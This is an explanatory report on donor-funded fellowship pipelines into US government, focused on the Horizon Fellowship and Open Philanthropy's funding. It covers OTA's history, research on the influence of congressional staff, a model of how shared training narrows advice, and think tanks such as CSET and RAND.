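# Donor-funded talent pipelines into government: AI policy compared with law, economics and defense

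## Why donors pay for government expertise, and what it means for views to narrow

A talent pipeline into government is an organized program that recruits, trains and pays people and places them in public offices or in bodies that advise officials. In the United States, these people are usually fellows, who work for a fixed term in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank (the host office) while an outside organization pays their salary. Foundations and wealthy individuals supply much of the money. Many are mission-driven funders, which give to advance a stated view of what matters and expect no financial return. Donors have funded pipelines for defense analysts, economists and lawyers, and more recently for specialists in artificial intelligence (AI).

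The host office gets skilled labor for free, and in exchange a private party gets some say over who advises officials on a bill. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much officials learn from the newcomers and whether they still hear opposing views. A pipeline can leave officials better informed while exposing them to less disagreement.

### The expertise Congress gave up

Congress has long worried about taking technical advice from interested parties. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees judging large research programs too often relied on testimony from "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized". In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies. Both remarks appear in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research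 Service.

In October 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early indications of the good and bad effects new technologies might have. OTA's appropriation grew from $2.0 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped OTA's staff, with a limit of 143 employees in its last decade, and OTA hired contractors for much of the specialist work. Over 23 years it completed about 750 assessments, background papers, memoranda and other products.

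A board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, set OTA's policy. The board's chair alternated between the House and Senate, and the director sat on the board without a vote. The board could request studies, as could committee chairs, either for themselves or for the senior minority member. OTA's reports set out options without recommending one. Both parties shared control of the agency, so nobody had to believe that its analysts had no opinions.

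The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) nevertheless closed on September 29, 1995. Critics complained that its reports took too long for the pace of legislation, that some showed bias, and that it answered to a narrow set of members. The most influential charge in the final debate was that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the closure was still only a threat. *The OTA Legacy*, the agency's own closing account and hardly a neutral one, countered that the General Accounting Office evaluated existing programs, the Research Service supplied quick information, and only OTA did deep technical analysis. Congress never repealed OTA's statute, but none of the several attempts to revive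 the office has got money into a final spending law.

The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took on part of the job. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science and technology unit with 49 analysts and plans for 140. The unit has since grown past 100 staff. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program*, they don't only assess technology but also audit federal research programs, write engineering guidance and build data tools for GAO's auditors. The unit's output is still respectable. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) counts 32 assessments, 53 two-page explainers and more than 90 technical consultations with Congress in 2024 alone. Eight of the 44 finished or current assessments listed in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027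 Budget Request* (2026) concern AI. Three of those cover generative AI, and the rest cover uses of AI in medicine, cybersecurity and the modeling of natural hazards.

The unit's funding is uncertain. In June 2025, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported a warning from Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, that a proposed cut would remove at least 2,200 people, 63 percent of the workforce, and reverse the effort to build scientific expertise inside Congress. The next year, Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that a House committee wanted to cut GAO's funding by 25 percent, while a Senate draft would raise its funding nearly 6 percent, to $860 million. Stopgap funding was due to expire on December 11, 2026. Even at the Senate's figure, GAO expects to have 10.2 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024.

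### What a donor buys

Companies fill some of the gap. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million together, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Those sums overstate spending on AI because they cover every subject the companies lobby on. Still, the four companies' combined spending slightly exceeds OTA's last annual budget, about $45 million in today's money. Companies also brief congressional staff directly, and they can outbid Congress for nearly anyone who understands the technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, told Transformer that aides keep asking for help with no more direction than that their boss wants to do something on AI.

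Funding a fellow in a House office can give a donor with strong views about AI, nuclear weapons or antitrust law a chance to influence policy. A House member may employ at most 18 permanent full-time staff to cover every subject the House deals with, so a fellow who knows one technical field is quite possibly the only person in the office who does. A busy aide may never open a report that the donor pays for, but a fellow writes the memo and may well stay in policy work after the grant ends.

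Funders' motives vary and are hard to judge from outside. One funder may want a particular bill passed, while another may think almost any technically literate aide is better than none. Both would pay for the same fellow in the same office, so how a donor selects and trains fellows is better evidence of its motives than the gift itself.

### How much staff matter

All this assumes that aides change what legislators do, because a donor gets little from paying for aides who simply carry out the wishes of the member who hired them. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1973 that aides did something close to that, but by 1989 he had conceded that they might have more influence than he had allowed.

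Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, put the question to a statistical test. They took House employment records and drew a tie between any two members who had employed the same aide in the current Congress or the two before it. They did this once for senior aides, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and again for a wider group that added policy staff such as legislative assistants. Then, for each of the seven Congresses from 1997 to 2010, they estimated whether members with a tie resembled each other more than their other characteristics would predict:

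y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is a member's score on one of two outcomes. The first is a legislative effectiveness score, which tracks how many bills a member sponsors and how far the bills get. The second is the member's position on a left-right scale of votes. X holds the ordinary predictors, which are committee posts and seniority for effectiveness, and party and district for the left-right position. Wy is the average score of the colleagues with whom the member shares staff. The number of interest is ρ, and a value of 0.04 means that a one-point rise in those colleagues' average goes with a rise of 0.04 in the member's own score.

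| Outcome | ρ, senior staff only (95% interval) | ρ, senior and policy staff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative effectiveness | 0.043 (0.010 to 0.096) | 0.013 (−0.015 to 0.037) |
| Voting record | −0.003 (−0.029 to 0.020) | 0.028 (0.013 to 0.047) |

Senior aides seem to carry skill at moving bills from one office to the next. An effect on votes appears only when policy staff are counted, which makes sense because they advise on the hundreds of minor votes that chiefs of staff have no time for. The effects are small. To illustrate ρ, Montgomery and Nyhan calculate that a committee chair's advantage spills over to members with staff ties to the chair by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. This calculation uses the 2003–04 Congress, when ρ was 0.193, more than four times the pooled figure. For voting, they calculate a spillover of about 2 percent of a standard deviation among Democrats.

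The pattern could also arise because members hire aides from like-minded colleagues. The two authors reran the analysis with ties that should have no effect: those created by junior aides and those that senior aides would create only in a later Congress. None of these placebo estimates was reliably above zero. But the interval for future ties extends to 0.071, which includes the main estimate of 0.043, and they accept that self-selection probably explains part of the pattern. In the Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico houses, legislators who share personal staff do not consistently vote more alike, so the finding may not apply outside Congress.

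The keyword search counted people with "fellow" in their job titles as policy staff, the group in which the voting effect appears, but nobody estimated an effect for fellows alone. Fewer than 50 of the 12,938 senior and policy aides in the data ever worked for members of both parties. On that record, ideas that a fellow carries from one House office to another will almost always stay within one party.

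If aides have some influence, it matters what they believe and whom they hear from. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018, *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*) asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors to guess what percentage of their member's constituents supported each of five policies. They then compared the guesses with estimates built mostly from a national survey of around 50,000 people. The guesses were poor. Of the staff who answered, 91 percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions. On repeal of the Affordable Care Act, every Democratic aide guessed too low and nearly every Republican aide guessed too high.

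Years of service in Congress made no difference to aides' accuracy, and a close election made little. Their errors were associated with their own opinions and the groups they relied on. Aides who favored a policy and aides who opposed it differed by 17 to 36 percentage points in how far they misjudged their constituents. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups were less accurate. That last result is hard to interpret because aides underrated support for the liberal position on four of the five issues. Contact with any group promoting that position would have moved their guesses toward the truth, whether or not the group knew anything about the district.

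Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also ran two experiments inside the survey. In one, half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, and the other half saw the same list plus a group that had given money to their member. Aides reported only how many of the groups on their list had given them a new perspective on a policy over the past year. The average was 2.84 for the short list and 3.30 for the long one, which implies that about 45 percent had gained a new perspective from a contributor (p = 0.098, two-tailed). The question did not cover whether the money had anything to do with it. In the other experiment, aides imagined getting a batch of letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62 percent thought them at least somewhat representative of the district, compared with 34 percent when they came from ordinary constituents and 29 percent when they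 came from members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

The sample is small, with 101 people from 91 offices and a response rate of 9.6 percent, and only 17 to 36 aides saw each type of letter. The study did not preregister its hypotheses, and it measured aides' beliefs rather than their effect on laws. The gaps in the guesses are large enough to hold up despite most of these limits, but the experiments are suggestive at best.

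### How a pipeline adds expertise

Fellows most obviously help by filling empty posts. If nobody in an office covers AI, a fellow who does is a gain almost regardless of their opinions. Fellows also explain how research applies to legislation. A legislator can't use a technical paper on how developers test a model until someone explains which clause of a bill it is relevant to, and few people in Congress can read both technical papers and bills.

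Third, expert aides can check what lobbyists claim. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which employs many people who understand chips and has a direct commercial interest in the rules on selling them. An aide can be useful without knowing as much as Nvidia's engineers, as long as they can spot the question the company left out of its briefing.

Pipelines can also keep people in public service who would otherwise leave for better pay. Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks privately funded technology fellowships are broadly good for this reason, although he also told Transformer that Congress could hire such people itself. There is some evidence that experienced staff help an office pass bills. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites a positive correlation, found by McCrain, between the total experience of an office's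 staff and the member's legislative effectiveness. However, the 2016 survey showed that experience does not help an office know what voters want.

### What narrowing is, and how it happens

Narrowing means a fall in the range of problems, evidence or policy options that officials hear seriously argued. A cohort of fellows who all agree with one another does not narrow that range if officials give an equal hearing to rival supply, meaning people from other pipelines who bring different views on the same subject. Officials who hear only one position lose something even if it is correct, because they cannot tell that it is.

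Whether a fellow narrows the range of views an office hears depends on what it heard before. An office that heard only company briefings before a fellow arrived may hear a wider range afterward, even if the fellow's views are entirely predictable.

Five mechanisms can push toward narrowing, and none needs bad faith:

- Screening. Whoever picks the fellows decides what a promising candidate looks like, and reviewers tend to find people who reason as they do more impressive.
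- Self-selection. A program that describes a problem as urgent draws applicants who already think so. Host offices then choose among these, and usually choose people they agree with. The placebo tests on House staff suggest that this sorting is real, and the 2016 survey suggests that it matters, since aides' own opinions colored their picture of the public.
- Shared training. Fellows who read the same papers and meet the same speakers learn a lot and also pick up the same omissions.
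- Dependence on one donor for a career. If one funder pays for the fellowship, then for the think tank that offers the next job, and then for the grant after that, criticizing the funder's priorities becomes expensive. Nobody has to issue a threat.
- Crowding out. A free expert makes one topic cheap for an office to work on. The hours come from somewhere, and a subject without a donor has no fellow to defend its place on the agenda.

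The two staff studies provide evidence on self-selection and the influence of outside contacts, but not on dependence or crowding out. Those would need evidence on particular programs, such as who paid for a fellow's later jobs. OTA is a useful comparison because the law put both parties on its board and let the minority request studies, whereas a private pipeline has such a check only if the funder chooses to build one. But OTA was also a single source of analysis that some members of Congress thought was biased, so public funding doesn't guarantee a range of views.

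### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a draft bill contains a serious flaw and an office has five trained advisers, each with a 30 percent chance of missing it. The office catches the flaw if any of them does. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent.

Now suppose that a fraction s of the time the five share one judgement, because they had the same training or defer to the same mentor. On those occasions they all miss the flaw together with probability 0.3. The rest of the time they judge independently. The chance that everyone misses it is then

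0.3s + 0.00243(1 − s)

| Advisers | Chance that all miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Five trained, always independent | 0.24% |
| Five trained, one shared judgement half the time | 15% |
| Five trained, always one shared judgement | 30% |
| The same five plus one independent trained outsider | 9% |
| The same five plus one independent untrained aide | 18% |
| One untrained aide who misses the flaw 60% of the time | 60% |

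In this setup, five advisers who always think alike are no more useful than one. One trained adviser is still much better than the untrained aide, so an office with no expertise gains even from a completely uniform pipeline. Uniformity is a loss when the office could instead have had five advisers from different places. Advisers from a rival source help a lot, even if they are less skilled. Adding the untrained aide to five identical experts cuts the failure rate from 30 percent to 18 percent, provided the aide judges independently.

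The ranking depends on the 0.3. If the shared training ignores a problem, five identical fellows might all miss it 80 percent of the time, and the untrained aide, who misses it 60 percent of the time, would do better alone. The fellows and the aide would do equally well if the fellows all missed it 60 percent of the time.

The model leaves out false alarms, which waste an office's time and damage its credibility. It assumes that one dissenting voice is enough, but the aides in the letter experiment gave very different weight to messages depending on who sent them. It also assumes that the five fellows add to the people an office already listens to rather than replace them.

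The model's main limitation is that it leaves out disagreement about values. It treats the flaw as something everyone would recognize once someone pointed it out, but many policy disputes are not like that. Two advisers can agree that a licensing rule for advanced AI would burden small companies and lower the risk of a disaster, and still disagree about whether to pass it because they weigh those outcomes differently. An office whose five advisers all give the most weight to preventing catastrophe can score 0.24 percent in the table and still never hear the case against the rule.

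## The Horizon Fellowship: AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Fellowship recruits people who know AI or biotechnology, teaches them how Washington works, and pays them to spend a year or two in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. Critics suspect that it fills offices with advisers who all put preventing an AI catastrophe first. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs it, replies that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. Outsiders can partly test both claims, because Horizon and its first funder have published a fair amount about whom they wanted and where those people went.

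### A foundation's trial project

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, got the idea from a problem he had in 2019 while recruiting staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that many people understood the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical people somewhere for training but found few suitable programs.

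CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy agreed to try out a fellowship. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive grants, so the funder housed the project while he ran it, and the first cohort bore its name. *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, lists a $2,869,940 award made in January 2022. Fifteen fellows began work on AI or biosecurity policy that summer. The award comes to about $191,000 per fellow, though some of the money went to host organizations and program costs.

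Open Philanthropy, the funder, described managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology as one of its top priorities. It expected US policy to shape those effects and wanted to help people "interested in our priority areas" find out whether policy work suited them. Applicants were expected to have an interest in the technologies' long-term effects, or experience or expertise relevant to those effects. This description would have been a poor fit for someone who studied biased hiring software and had no interest in the longer term, though someone who knew the arguments about catastrophe and disagreed with them could still have qualified.

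Horizon then became a separate nonprofit, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one funder among several, and the magazine named two others, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The funding was still lopsided. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times that first year's spending.

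### From application to government desk

Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on August 30, 2026. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon expected to make most offers by the end of November. According to its announcement, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants need knowledge of a technology, gained through a job, a research project or private study, but no policy experience.

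Training runs for about ten weeks, from January to March. It is part-time and mostly online so that fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos and hear from people with experience in policy. The course ends with a weekend in Washington.

Matching follows in April and May. Fellows choose which offices and think tanks to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. The hosts interview the fellows and choose whom they want. Most fellows get more than one offer.

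Placements usually start in the summer, when Horizon begins paying fellows a full-time salary. The host supervises their work. According to Coefficient Giving, fellows in the executive branch do research, write and edit policy documents, help coordinate with other agencies and brief senior officials. Most placements last 12 months, with a possible second term. In the early cohorts, a fellow could spend one year at a think tank and the next in government. Agencies can take fellows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets staff of some nonprofits serve temporarily in federal posts. Congress has its own rules.

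Hosts can turn down any individual, but they have less control over the pool. Horizon matches nearly 100 percent of its fellows, so almost everyone it picks in November arrives in Washington the following summer. If screening narrows the range of views, it does so when Horizon selects its fellows. Neither the acceptance rate nor the way Horizon marks the work test appears to be public. According to a tax filing reproduced by Civic Intelligence, Horizon has conflict-of-interest policies for choosing fellows. Such policies normally cover reviewers who know an applicant personally, but not those who favor like-minded people.

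In 2026, Horizon added the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a better-paid program for people with enough experience to be useful in an executive branch office immediately. Its terms, from *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), appear here beside those of the regular fellowship.

| Level | Typical experience | Where | Base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
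| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | Think tanks only, 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 or more years, or a PhD | Congress, agencies or think tanks, 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow (new for 2027) | 12 or more years | Same as fellow | $190,000 and up |
| Rapid response fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | Executive branch | $170,000 to $200,000 and up |
| Rapid response senior fellow | 10 to 15 years or more | Executive branch | From $250,000 |

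Regular fellows also get $17,000 toward benefits and $3,000 for professional development. At those rates, 35 mid-level fellows would cost about $5.3 million a year, roughly a fifth of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025.

Horizon's pay has moved away from its original reasoning. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000, and Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that the program attracted people who would never work for a government salary. Mid-level pay has since risen by 24 percent, which is reasonable after three years of inflation. But a rapid response senior fellow starts at $250,000, while the general federal pay scale stops a little under $200,000. An agency that wanted to keep such a fellow as a regular employee would usually have to ask them to take a large pay cut.

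### Numbers and later careers

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has more than doubled its annual intake of fellows since 2022. In a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, it said it had placed more than 80 fellows in full-time positions since 2022 and was training and placing 35 more that year, its largest cohort. In a July announcement, it said it had over 100 fellows and alumni.

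Horizon says more than 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to full-time roles in policy and government, with employers including a national commission on biotechnology and the Departments of State and War. Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, put the share at 100 percent in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, when there were just over 50 alumni. It also interviewed several current and former fellows, who all thought Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service and planned to stay in it.

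These are good figures for a training program, but they don't show how many people would have reached the same jobs anyway. Everyone counted had applied for a policy career and passed a competitive selection. A fairer test would follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place and count how many entered government without Horizon's help. Founders Pledge itself thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

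"Policy and government" also covers both permanent civil servants, whose pay doesn't depend on a donor, and think tank analysts. Some of the think tanks that hire in this field take money from the same foundation that launched the fellowship. A breakdown of alumni by employer, and by who funds the employer, would largely show how many have careers that depend on one donor.

### The 2026 additions

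The Career Accelerator runs online from September to May and serves people who aren't ready for a full-time placement or don't want one. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists the people it suits: mid-career professionals who need money and contacts for a transition of 3 to 12 months, academics who want to do policy projects alongside their research, and experienced policy staff who have recently become interested in AI. The last group could add views that the fellowship misses, because they formed their opinions about government before forming any about AI.

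The Rapid Response Fellowship departs further from the original model. In the regular program, the fellow and the host choose the subject of the work, but here Horizon chose AI security in advance for every placement. The field is broad, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, supply chains and competition with China, and agencies had been asking for help. Still, a donor-funded program that offers senior experts on security and none on, say, AI in welfare decisions is a fairly clear case of crowding out, whatever the fellows themselves believe.

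Zwetsloot has never presented fellowships as a permanent fix. He told the Chronicle that government needed this expertise in-house and that the programs were too small to meet the demand. Progress toward in-house expertise has been slow, at least in the House. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign...*, reported in October that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first, with a fellow his office was recruiting itself. Moran said that in every other office, the person who handles AI also covers several other subjects.

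### What Politico reported in 2023

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Other outlets soon picked up the story. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune's newsletter, described an organization with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic that was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, presented the arrangement as the work of a left-wing billionaire.

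The Senate placements were the most important part of the story. The dozen or so fellows were a tiny share of the thousands of people who work for Congress, but Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana each had one in their office. These three senators were working with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, on the Senate's plan for AI legislation.

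Politico also pointed to a 2022 document about the fellowship that welcomed applicants who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks and also claimed to value ideological diversity. The two are compatible, since a cohort can include Republicans, Democrats and libertarians who all think that advanced AI might kill a great many people. A host office choosing fellows by party would consider that cohort diverse, but a critic who cares about which AI problems get attention would not.

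The word "covertly" was too strong. Open Philanthropy had published the names and biographies of its 15 inaugural fellows, and a separate grant page listed their hosts and the total cost. Anyone who knew to look could have found the arrangement, but a lobbyist or citizen who met a fellow in a Senate office would have had no particular reason to check.

### Present harms

Two of the critics who spoke to Politico were Deborah Raji, who researches AI accountability at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They complained that talk of future catastrophe takes attention from harm that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. When the Chronicle put a version of this criticism to Zwetsloot, he said that Horizon had kept a "really hands-off relationship"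 with Open Philanthropy from the beginning, that it was careful to take no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts set their own agendas.

The selection criteria give the critics some support. The original program asked for a link to long-term effects, and the effective altruism movement lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and many of its members put catastrophic AI risk near the top of their priorities. But the label is not Horizon's own. Horizon now asks applicants for expertise in a technology and willingness to work on hard policy problems, and its criteria don't mention the long term. It also advertises through ordinary university careers offices, and Binghamton, Wisconsin and Rutgers have circulated its calls. On paper, at least, the program is now broader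 than the one Open Philanthropy launched.

Fellows' work is more varied than the criticism suggests. Zwetsloot's examples included auditing AI tools for equity, which is the critics' own subject, as well as technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. Another fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' program of free Covid tests and masks. Zwetsloot chose these examples to make a point, so they show that such work happens but not how common it is.

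The Senate's plan is a better test, because fellows worked in three of the offices behind it. Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published it in May 2024, and its most prominent recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defense to $32 billion a year. The plan asked committees to look into long-term risks but did not call for a licensing system for AI developers. If the fellows were there to make Congress put catastrophe first, they had little success. Raji and Venkatasubramanian could fairly reply that the plan did little about present harms either. Companies, universities and dozens of other groups also had access to the senators, so it is hard to credit or blame the fellows for any part of the result.

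### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the payments themselves. He argued that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the rules for their field, and called this "a conflict of interest."

Horizon states that it takes no corporate or government money, according to the grants directory fundsforNGOs, but its donors have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Some fellows have also come straight from AI companies. Zwetsloot responded that former employees are often quite critical of the companies they left, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

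Stretton's objection is stronger when the interest is a cause rather than profit. Here, a foundation that wants the government to take AI risk seriously pays people to work on AI in the government. In its defense, Horizon cites its fundraising policy. It refuses money from anyone who seems to want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes, and it works independently of the donors it accepts. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, also defended the program's independence to Politico. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and it says it does not screen applicants for ideology.

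The donor policy rules out a donor who wants a particular bill passed. It does little about a donor who expects technically trained people with worries about AI to reach roughly the right conclusions by themselves. Such a donor doesn't need to attach conditions and can honestly say there are none. Open Philanthropy's account of its motives in 2022 fits this description quite well, since it named a subject and a kind of person but didn't ask for any particular policy. The donor policy is probably worth having, but it can't settle how much the funder's priorities shape the cohort.

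Critics also asked for better disclosure. Horizon publishes who its fellows are and where they go, which is more than lobbying firms reveal about their contacts with staff. Its funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and later recommends where it should go. The filing names the charity but not the donor. The National Philanthropic Trust's entry gives the purpose as "health".

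The same compilation shows much smaller gifts from named sources, including $104,741 from Giving What We Can, an effective altruism organization, and a grant from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The nearly $11 million from the two large funds might come from dozens of people with different views, or mostly from one, so it is impossible to tell from these filings how far Horizon has moved beyond its first funder. Horizon could clear this up by publishing the share of its budget that comes from its largest donor.

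### What fellows do and believe

The Washington Examiner cited export controls on advanced chips as a policy that served effective altruists' goals. According to Horizon's published profiles, one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls". Another, a data scientist, worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers such controls, and studied how they might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay on in government.

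Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also hosted a fellow. During the fellowship, his office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, jointly wrote letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, but the final act left it out. Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

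The Examiner's evidence of donor influence is thin. It cites two profiles out of dozens, and support for export controls doesn't mark anyone as an effective altruist. National security hawks want the controls for their own reasons, and Banks didn't need a fellow to make him suspicious of China. More likely, a fellow gave his office more capacity to pursue something it already wanted. That could still matter, because an office with a free expert on chips can write more letters and better amendments, and a donor who agrees with the office gets more of the policy it likes without changing anyone's mind.

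An anonymous source close to the institute and sympathetic to it told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some are skeptical of both. Some fellows have published essays that attack apocalyptic arguments about AI or oppose burdensome regulation, which partly supports this account. Outsiders cannot tell how common such views are, because there appears to be no public survey of fellows' views. There also appears to be no public record of fellows who left early or why.

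Some people have tried to infer fellows' politics from those of effective altruists in general. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites the movement's 2024 survey, in which 70 percent of respondents were left-leaning, 11.9 percent in the center, 7.3 percent libertarian and 4.5 percent right-leaning. The 2,078 respondents chose to take part, and nobody knows how well they represent the movement. Effective altruists are also just one of the pools from which Horizon recruits, and the share of fellows who come from it is unknown.

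The placement record suggests that the pool's politics are a poor guide to the fellows', or at least to where they will work. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If fellows matched the survey, ignoring centrists, and worked only for their own side, about 6 percent, or one of the 15, would be in Republican offices. Counting every libertarian as a Republican raises that to about two. So either Horizon recruits many people from outside the movement, or its left-leaning fellows are quite willing to work for Republicans. Horizon has also placed fellows at the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, which would be unlikely hosts for a program aimed at the left.

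A fellowship balanced by party may still not be balanced on AI. Concern about AI catastrophe doesn't follow party lines closely, and Banks's joint letters with Warren show the same for the narrower issue of chips. A Republican office and a Democratic office could each take a fellow and hear the same views on AI risk. The survey's questions were about left and right, so it doesn't measure this.

Horizon's connection with effective altruism may now be a greater danger to Horizon than to the offices that host its fellows. Nolan and Forlini report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has called its ideology dangerous. In mid-September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Horizon had just recruited a cohort for urgent work in the executive branch,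 and it lists the Department of War among its alumni's employers. A political appointee who takes those attacks seriously has an easy reason to refuse a fellow whose salary traces back to Moskovitz. The number of rapid response fellows who have been placed is not yet public.

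## AI policy think tanks that share a main donor: CSET, RAND and CNAS

Some Horizon fellows spend their year at think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which launched Horizon, also funds AI work at several of those think tanks. CSET, the Georgetown University center where Horizon's co-founder used to recruit staff, has received almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. The RAND Corporation, a large nonprofit that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a smaller national security think tank, have also received millions from Open Philanthropy but have other income.

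A think tank can employ someone on and off for a whole career, while a fellowship lasts a year or two. It publishes their reports, sends them to brief congressional staff and testify at hearings, and may rehire them when they leave government. Most of President Biden's top AI officials went to universities and think tanks after he left office, and some joined AI companies, according to Pirate Wires, a technology outlet.

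One of CSET's founding goals, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, was to prepare staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". By 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Its former staff worked at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and some current staff were fellows in government.

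### Jason Matheny's route

Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, has moved between government and think tanks. He directed the research agency of the US intelligence community before starting the center in 2019, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which the House Science Committee published. In March 2021 he moved to the White House to lead policy on technology and national security. He became RAND's chief executive in July 2022, and in September 2023 he joined the five-member trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

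Open Philanthropy's case for its first CSET grant relied heavily on Jason Matheny, the center's founding director. The foundation praised his standing with defense and intelligence officials and his attention to the risks of new technology, and believed he shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively. It also warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left two years later, and within months the foundation gave CSET another $38.9 million. After he joined RAND, the foundation began giving money there too, to be spent at his discretion.

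Other people moved between the same organizations. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner found that Horizon's senior director for programs and its co-founder had both worked at CSET. Jeff Alstott worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny and was later a senior scientist at RAND.

Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House is the best documented. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought him in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the federal government reimbursed it monthly, so the public paid for his time in office, which is not the case for a Horizon fellow. But the donor had funded CSET, where Buchanan was working when Matheny, its former director, needed an AI expert.

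### The grants and the reasons for them

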